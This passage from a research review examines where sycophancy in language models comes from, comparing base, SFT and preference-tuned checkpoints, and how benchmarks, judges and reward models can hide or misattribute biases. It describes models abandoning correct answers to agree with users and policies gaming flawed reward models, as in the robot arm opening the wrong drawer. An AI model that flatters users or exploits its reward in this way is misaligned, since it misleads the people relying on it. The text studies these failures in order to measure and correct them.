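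Filtering matters most in ELEPHANT. Base models often produced repetitive or irrelevant text, so a judge model removed incoherent replies, keeping only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies, depending on the model and dataset. This raised OLMo 3's base score from 36.9% to 52.9%, which reduced the apparent effect of SFT from 47 points to 31. Neither figure is clearly right, since the replies the judge kept may answer easier or more emotional requests than the rest. Yao and colleagues had a similar problem with OLMo-2's base model, which they left out of the two-turn test because it stopped answering with a letter.

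A second conflict concerns claims placed in the prompt. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested base and final models from five families on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong labels. Four of the five base models almost never switched to the answer the cue favoured. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times in the whole study, and its final version switched about 5,950 times. In OLMo-2, the switching rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

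Yao and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results are compatible because flip rates measure what post-training adds, while the push measures what was there before. This can't be the whole answer, because in their own data, base models flipped more often than the firmer final models when a claim came before the question. Both studies tested four of the same model families, so the prompts or the scoring must differ in a way that affects the results.

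Some of Gupta and colleagues' base models may have barely been answering the questions. The researchers gave base and final models identical prompts, using the final model's tokenizer, and took the most likely of 16 letters as the answer. A base model that picked the same letter every time would be right on some questions by luck and would never flip. In part of ELEPHANT, where models judged whether a poster had behaved badly, two base models did give almost the same verdict whatever the post said. OLMo 3's base model excused the poster on 99.7% of posts and SmolLM3's on 0.2%. Base accuracy on the plain questions, and how often each letter was chosen, would show whether Gupta and colleagues' models did the same.

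### Sycophancy directions inside the network

Several teams looked for the origin of sycophancy in the models' hidden states. They usually average the hidden states that accompany sycophantic answers and subtract the average for other answers, which gives a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can then add this direction to the hidden state during generation, a technique called steering. If steering makes the model more sycophantic, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour.

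*Don't Blame The Preferences* used the opinion test to build such a direction for each final model. On 20 new prompts, steering along it at one middle layer raised a judge's sycophancy score (out of 100) by about 27 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but only 7 in OLMo 3. Random directions of the same size had little effect. The researchers then measured how strongly samples of each model's training data activated the direction.

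SFT and preference data had similar sycophancy scores on average. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets all came from SFT. The researchers infer that SFT exposed the models to more sycophancy, though they describe the scores as suggestive rather than proof of a cause.

The highest-scoring datasets give reason to doubt that the direction tracks only sycophancy. In OLMo 3, the top scorer was a set of school arithmetic problems about invented people, such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle, and solving these doesn't involve flattering anyone. The researchers found that high-scoring data often contained named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a friendly style. On the opinion test, strong steering lowered the sycophancy score whether they added the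 direction or subtracted it. They think this is partly because steering generally pushed the model towards answering "Agree", even when siding with the user meant answering "Disagree".

For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also depended on which checkpoint the direction came from. Rankings based on the base and final models had a correlation of 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91.

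Exposure is also a poor measure of influence for preference data. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so a pair of equally sycophantic answers does little to make the model more sycophantic, however strongly both activate the direction. The relevant quantity is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This difference was positive on average in all three preference datasets, so by this measure preference training favoured sycophancy in every model, including those whose SycEval scores it lowered.

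Gupta and colleagues used directions to test what a base model already represents. They took the prompts on which a final model had given in to the cue or resisted it, ran them through its base model, and tried to use the base model's hidden states to distinguish the two groups. They measured success by the probability that a prompt from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so guessing would give 0.5. To account for differences in question difficulty, they repeated the test with the cue removed.

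Except in Qwen, the cue improved the base models' results by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the final models, the directions beat guessing by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues conclude that later training amplifies the signal three to five times. However, they subtracted the effect of question difficulty only from the base models' figures, which exaggerates the contrast. For a user's suggested answer, the cue closest to sycophancy, the uncorrected scores differed much less, at 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the final ones. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already respond to such claims.

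The same team traced OLMo-2's directions through its training. Most of the change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At that point, the directions predicted when the model would give in to the user almost as well as the final model's directions did, and the two sets were closely aligned (a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means they point the same way).

Viktor Moskvoretskii and colleagues place the origin of sycophancy much earlier. Yao and colleagues report that this team found a sycophancy direction very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, and that the finished assistant inherited it unchanged. *Don't Blame The Preferences* instead describes the directions in the same work as largely formed and stable by early mid-training, which comes after the main part of pretraining. On either account, the sycophantic behaviour could still begin later, because a base model could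 represent flattery after training on plenty of it without using that representation when it answers.

Detecting sycophancy inside a model is much easier than finding its cause. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize when a model was about to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Gemma-3, a classifier reading the model's main hidden state reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering the model by altering that state had erratic effects. Steering a small set of attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, worked better. In Llama 3.2, it cut the rate of switching from 51.7% to 25.0%.

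Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues as evidence that base models give in to users about half the time. This may be a misreading. The tables by Genadi and colleagues use "Base" to label a model without steering, and the sample replies apologize to the user and read like those of a trained assistant.

### Little room for the score to rise

If an SFT model already gives in to objections on 97% of questions, preference training can raise that rate by at most three percentage points. Blank and colleagues tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using 11 objections that named no answer and six that named a wrong one. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

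| Model | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

The first column shows the large increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy after DPO that the previous section described. A researcher who had only the second column would conclude that DPO had no effect. The same two checkpoints differ by only 3.3 points on SycEval, possibly because every SycEval challenge names an answer.

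Blank and colleagues kept only questions that all 49 of their checkpoints answered correctly, so the questions were easy and the models were probably confident in their answers. That would explain why the rates in the first column are lower than many of those Yao and colleagues reported. Blank and colleagues also started from the SFT models, so their results don't show how much sycophancy SFT had already added.

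Even well below 100%, the same reward for agreement raises a model's agreement rate by fewer percentage points when the model already agrees most of the time, as the $p(1-p)$ formula from the previous section implies. Log-odds correct for this. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 rose from 72.1% to 84.8% during SFT and to 92.0% during preference training. The second increase is little more than half the first in percentage points (7.2 against 12.7), but the two are almost equal in log-odds (0.72 against 0.77). By this measure, preference training had about as much effect as SFT.

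Some sycophancy scores did not rise after preference training even though they had room to. SmolLM3 scored 91.8% on the opinion test before and after preference training, but an earlier checkpoint had scored 96.1%, so a higher score was possible. Tülu 3's SycEval score was near 50%, with ample room to rise or fall, and preference training lowered it. In both cases, the preference data probably did not favour the kind of sycophancy the test measured.

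### Who wrote the SFT answers

Finding sycophancy after SFT doesn't rule out human approval as the cause. Developers often use answers from existing commercial or open assistants as SFT data, and those assistants have usually had preference training themselves. If raters' preferences made the older assistant sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating its answers, before any preference training of its own.

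*Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges this possibility and describes a first check. The researchers scored pairs of replies that people had written on Reddit, where votes showed which reply other users preferred. The replies activated the sycophancy direction less than either SFT or preference data did. But a direction that responds to cheerful wording would also give most Reddit comments a low score, because people write differently from assistants. The preferred reply in each pair scored higher only about 52% of the time, which suggests that these voters preferred sycophancy at most slightly.

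Blank and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can become more sycophantic by imitating an assistant. They gave OLMo 3's SFT model more supervised training on the preferred answers from its DPO data, without the rejected answers. Many of the preferred answers were written by Qwen3-32B, a finished assistant. The model then gave way to 21.3% of objections that didn't name an answer, up from 12.5%. This increase was a little under half of the one DPO produced, but the exact fraction means little because the supervised run used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's.

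Instruction tuning may influence even a base model. Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for an unusual result, though they could not test it. Qwen2.5's base version gave way to their cues more often than its final version did (about 5,580 times against 3,680).

### Retraining to separate the stages

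Blank and colleagues also showed that one stage can have opposite effects with different data. Tülu 3's original DPO stage reduced how often the model gave way to objections that didn't name an answer, from 11.4% to 7.0%. They then repeated DPO from the same SFT model with the same prompts, but used answers generated by the two Qwen3 models that wrote many of OLMo 3's preference pairs. This raised the rate from 11.4% to 27.0%, although the model gave way less often to objections that named a wrong answer, down from 71.4% to 59.7%.

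Comparing published checkpoints can't show what preference training would have done after different SFT, because each recipe supplies only one sequence of stages, and the missing combinations could change the conclusion. Suppose researchers build two SFT datasets with the same prompts, one with answers from a sycophantic assistant and one with answers from a less sycophantic model of similar ability. They train a model on each dataset, then train one copy of each model on preference pairs that favour sycophancy, train another on pairs that don't, and give a third no preference training. The rates below are invented.

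| SFT answers | No preference training | Neutral pairs | Pairs favouring sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sycophantic assistant | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| From the less sycophantic model | 15% | 15% | 20% or 55% |

A published recipe would show only the rise from 50% to 55% in the top row, which makes preference training look unimportant. The last cell of the bottom row shows whether that is true. If that cell is 20%, preference training adds five points regardless of the earlier training, and the SFT answers account for most of the sycophancy. If it is 55%, preference training can produce all of the sycophancy alone, and cleaning up the SFT data would not lower the final rate unless developers also changed the preference pairs.

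Neutral pairs are hard to make. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy, and the model trained on the rest was no less sycophantic. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Choosing two teacher models that give in equally often but differ in answer quality would probably work better than deleting suspicious pairs.

Researchers could test whether human approval acts through the SFT data by fine-tuning models on answers from two versions of one assistant, saved before and after its preference training on human ratings. If the later version's answers produce a more sycophantic model, approval has influenced a stage that contains no preference data. Each training setup needs several seeds, and the tests should include a neutral follow-up, a bare objection and a specific wrong answer, placed both before the question and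 after the model's reply.

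## How the choice of benchmark changes the explanation

Earlier sections showed how leaked test problems, strict answer formats and the choice of measure (such as how often a claim flips a model's answer) can create or hide an effect. Other measurement problems are harder to notice because the benchmark works as designed. The judge may give higher scores to answers with the flaw that researchers are studying, a reward model may have to score answers unlike those it was tested on, and a correction may shift a bias onto a feature that nobody measures.

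### When the judge also prefers long answers

AlpacaEval is a widely used test that gives chat models 805 instructions. A judge model compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with a reference answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Usually, the same version of GPT-4 writes the reference answers and judges the comparisons.

Suppose a team wants to know whether DPO makes answers better or only longer. If the benchmark's judge tends to pick longer answers, both explanations predict a higher win rate, so the benchmark can't distinguish them.

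Yann Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024, the length-controlled win rate. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices for one model:

$$p(\text{win}\mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta\ell_x/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the reference. $\Delta\ell_x$ is how much longer the model's answer to instruction $x$ is than the reference answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so a very large length difference counts only slightly more than a large one. The last term adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which comes from the results of many models.

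After fitting the regression, the benchmark's software sets the length term to zero, recomputes the probability of winning on each instruction and averages the results. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the references. For example, with $\theta=-1$ and $\phi=1$, and ignoring difficulty, the regression predicts a 44% chance of winning for an answer one standard deviation longer than its reference. Without the length term, the chance falls to 27%.

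The estimate depends on the quality of the data near equal length. If a model's answers are almost always much longer than the references, the regression has to extrapolate. Like a length-balanced reward model, the regression also undervalues answers that are longer because they contain more information.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that extra words alone did not make the LLM judge prefer an answer. When they repeated each GPT-4 answer three times in a row, the repeated version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. They also asked GPT-4 for concise and detailed answers and had people compare these with the reference answers.

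| GPT-4's answers | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because it moves the win rates away from human judgement. But the human raters saw the same answers of unequal length as the judge did. If they overvalue length too, a good correction should move the win rates away from their ratings. The comparison would be informative only if the human ratings were free of the bias that the correction is meant to remove.

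Matching answer lengths beforehand makes the regression unnecessary. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each test answer with the reference in its own range. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The last column below restates the shrinkage in log-odds, which suit such low win rates better than percentage points.

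| Model size | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval | Gain at matched length | Shrinkage in points | Shrinkage in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 | 3.20 | 32% | 47% |
| 13 billion | 6.47 | 5.10 | 21% | 44% |
| 70 billion | 8.33 | 6.96 | 16% | 33% |

DPO therefore did more than lengthen the answers. The share of its gain that came from length depends on the unit of measurement, and for the largest model it doubles from a sixth to a third when the unit changes.

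The matched test also changed which references the answers were compared with. DPO lengthened the largest model's average answer from 184 words to 267, so many of its answers moved from the first length range into the second, where the references are longer. If GPT-4's longer references are also better, the trained model was compared with better answers, and some of the shrinkage isn't caused by bias in the judge.

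The regression doesn't fully remove the influence of length either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues on a model that follows instructions about length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful. Still, the reported leads of new loss functions on this benchmark are often a few points, and a change in length could produce a lead of that size.

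### When the test answers differ from the policy's

Researchers usually check a reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs and count how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. RewardBench is the best-known collection of such pairs. The policy then trains against the reward model and starts writing answers that were not in the test.

Even a fixed test set can favour a biased reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set in which the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer scores 58%. Suppose a length-biased model is right on 85% of the pairs where the longer answer is preferred and 45% of the others, while an unbiased model is right on 67% of both. The biased model scores 68.2% overall and ranks first. If the two kinds of pair were equally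 common, it would score 65% and rank second.

Zhao and colleagues don't regard a small drop in accuracy as a failure of their length correction. The correction lowered accuracy where the preferred answer was longer and raised it where the preferred answer was shorter.

A similar weakness shows up in RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, its top-ranked reward model was right on 89.0% of pairs when style favoured the better answer and on 46.6% when style favoured the worse one. The headline average of 70.1% does not show that the model did worse than chance when style favoured the worse answer.

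Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of training. Lamparth and colleagues report that Wen's team trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each one. They then scored the policies using each of the other reward models as the gold standard. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means identical rankings. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, and testing them on more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

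Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models but much less useful for choosing between good ones. The gold standards here were also reward models, so the correlation with human judgement could be higher or lower. Kim and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that accuracy on fixed pairs imperfectly predicts behaviour after optimization.

Ivison and colleagues made a smaller comparison, of four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the PPO policy with the lowest average on their other benchmarks, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. But the four averages were within 1.2 points, each came from a single run, and the KL penalty differed between reward models. This is very weak evidence that a higher RewardBench score leads to a worse policy.

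### A reward model that passed its test

A robotics experiment shows more clearly how a reward model can pass an accuracy test and still train a policy to behave wrongly. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward model, Robometer, scored camera images of each attempt. On the untrained policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

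Training against the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the researchers rewarded actual task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A team that checked only the reward model's accuracy and the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

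Robometer's accuracy looked good because most failures were easy to recognize. Let $\lambda$ be the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure is then a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all failures}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other failures}}$$

Successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. But wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, so a reward model that couldn't tell the drawers apart could still reach 91% overall by recognizing all the other failures.

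The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy explains why both outcomes became more common, since both scored well above the starting policy's average. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.55, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.50, and the remaining 69% score 0.10. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy succeeds 29% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 22% of the time. The reward model correctly scores success above opening the wrong drawer, but it scores both far above the other failures.

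Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that compares each failure's score, before training, with the scores of the attempts it could replace. The check predicted the direction of the result in all nine studies where they tried it. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted that one of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

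These were robot policies with a few easily labelled outcomes. A chatbot's answers are harder to sort into competing kinds, but the same formula applies. A flattering answer can become more common without outscoring a good correction, as long as it outscores most of what the model would otherwise write.

### Corrections that move the bias

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens after researchers correct a reward model for one bias, such as a preference for length. The correction makes the reward depend less on that feature, but optimization may then shift the policy towards a correlated feature that also raises its score. They call this reward bias substitution.

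They define a feature as spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. Their classification compares a policy optimized for the original reward with one optimized for the corrected reward. The result depends on whether average true quality has changed and whether the average of any spurious feature, other than the one the correction targets, has changed.

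| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their main theorem states that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even for a benchmark with access to the true quality of every answer in the test set.

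The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the test set but end differently. In a version with two spurious features, length $\ell$ and confidence $c$, the reward is $\ell + c + q$, where $q$ is true quality. The correction subtracts $\ell$, leaving $c + q$. In the test answers, $\ell$, $c$ and $q$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

On this test set, the original reward picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and the corrected reward does so 75% of the time. The corrected reward is also uncorrelated with length, so the correction has worked by every available measure.

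What happens in training depends on the starting policy, in whose answers the features may be correlated. If its answers are normally distributed, optimizing a reward with a weight of 1 on length raises average length by $1/\beta$. It also raises every other feature by that feature's correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward undoes these changes. With $\beta=1$, four starting policies give four results:

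| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, both rewards and the true quality function are the same in every row, so any score based only on them must be the same too. In the third row, the starting policy's long answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more caveats. Rewarding length had kept confidence low, and the correction lets it rise.

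### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a test set that differs from the starting policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if the test answers come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, researchers can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. Luo and colleagues used the same idea in their check, which worked for small amounts of training.

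The theorem shows that four awkward starting policies exist, but not how often such cases arise, so fixed tests could still be right most of the time. Wen and colleagues' correlations are better evidence on that question.

The definition of substitution is broader than its name suggests because it counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the published proof, length and confidence would be positively correlated, so removing length from the reward also lowers confidence. Few people would call that a bias moving elsewhere. Making the correlation negative, as in the table above, fixes the example without affecting the theorem.

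A correction may also change the size of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy stays closer to its starting point and many features change at once. This rescaling doesn't affect accuracy on pairs, which depends only on which score is higher. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

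To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. They subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every 100 tokens, using values of 0, 4 and 8 with four seeds each. At $\lambda = 8$, shortening an answer by 50 tokens raises its reward by four points.

The model was tested for accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA, it also stated the probability that its answer was right.

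| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points at the highest penalty. A researcher who looked only at length and MMLU would miss this and report that the penalty removed the length bias without hurting performance. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at that penalty runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop is statistically significant. Training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

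The evidence that the pressure moved onto confidence is much weaker. The model became more overconfident, as the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. But only four of those 19 points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from more wrong answers. The model's stated probabilities also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. If confidence had not risen slightly, or if they had not measured it, the same run would count as overcorrection. A developer who diagnoses substitution will try to correct the reward for confidence as well, while one who diagnoses overcorrection will weaken the penalty.

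Their proposed mechanism is plausible. Other studies have found that reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident, and a length penalty discourages caveats. But the researchers did not test whether their reward model favoured confidence in the answers the trained policy wrote, and they did not count refusals. A simpler possibility is that pressure to be brief made the model's answers worse directly.

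A weaker influence from the reward model's score can't explain why TriviaQA accuracy fell below its starting level. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a large penalty does reduce that influence, but training on that score alone had not improved accuracy.

To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could do more runs with the penalty still at 8 but with the reward adjusted so that answers of equal length and content score the same however confident they sound. If accuracy recovers, the penalty had lowered it by changing how confident the answers sounded. If accuracy stays near 41%, the penalty lowered it in some other way.

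### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 publications on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success, which requires measuring both true quality and the other spurious features in the trained policy's answers. Twelve reported that the trained policy gave better answers but tracked at most two other features. Thirteen did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the trained policy's answers.

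For each of the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting. The other 25 corrections did not necessarily fail, because the standard is demanding and a method can work well without having been proved to.

One of the five is Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO, which had improved win rates in comparisons between runs with different values of $\beta$. With $\beta$ held at 0.05 on Reddit summaries, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the difference insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Either way, the win rates don't establish whether the summaries got worse, because the GPT-4 judge may have preferred the longer ones.

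For two of the five methods, the evidence of harm comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. One of these two methods, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and had each model choose the best of 64 answers per prompt.

| Average strength of the correlation between reward and length | Before | After |
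|---|---|---|
| Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts | 0.316 | 0.037 |
| Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Among answers to the same GSM8K problem | 0.076 | 0.096 |

By the first measure, the correction almost eliminated the bias. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the dependence on length grew slightly. The two measures can differ because some prompts call for longer answers and also receive higher scores. Subtracting a single curve for all prompts then overcorrects for length, and three of the five reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval prompts.

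With one reward model, the share of correct GSM8K answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. With the other four, it changed by at most 0.6 points. Length-controlled win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two, never by more than two points. Lamparth and colleagues treat the two falls with caution because length also affects this win rate.

### Measuring several features of the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the changes in the trained policy's true quality and spurious features are enough to classify a correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice for deciding what to measure. They suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with starting models from two different families.

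In the GRPO experiment, measuring more than length and multiple-choice accuracy revealed damage that those two alone would have missed. A wider set of measurements can also rule out an explanation. If accuracy falls while confidence and sycophancy stay the same, neither can have replaced length in that run. But an unmeasured feature could have, and measuring more features makes it more likely that one changes by chance.

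True quality also remains hard to measure without a judge model, since factual questions cover only part of what people want from an assistant.

Testing a correction at several strengths can help explain why it reduced quality. If a mild length penalty improves quality and a strong one reduces it, the strong one went too far. If every strength reduces quality, the extra length was probably useful. In the GRPO runs, the weakest setting the researchers tried was $\lambda=4$. Accuracy was slightly lower there, but the difference was within the margin of error.

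Each feature can also need more than one measure. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and posts. When the models instead gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with answer length.

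A reward that favours short answers might therefore also favour endorsement. The GRPO results don't establish whether this happened, because the sycophancy test measured only how often the model changed its answer after an objection.
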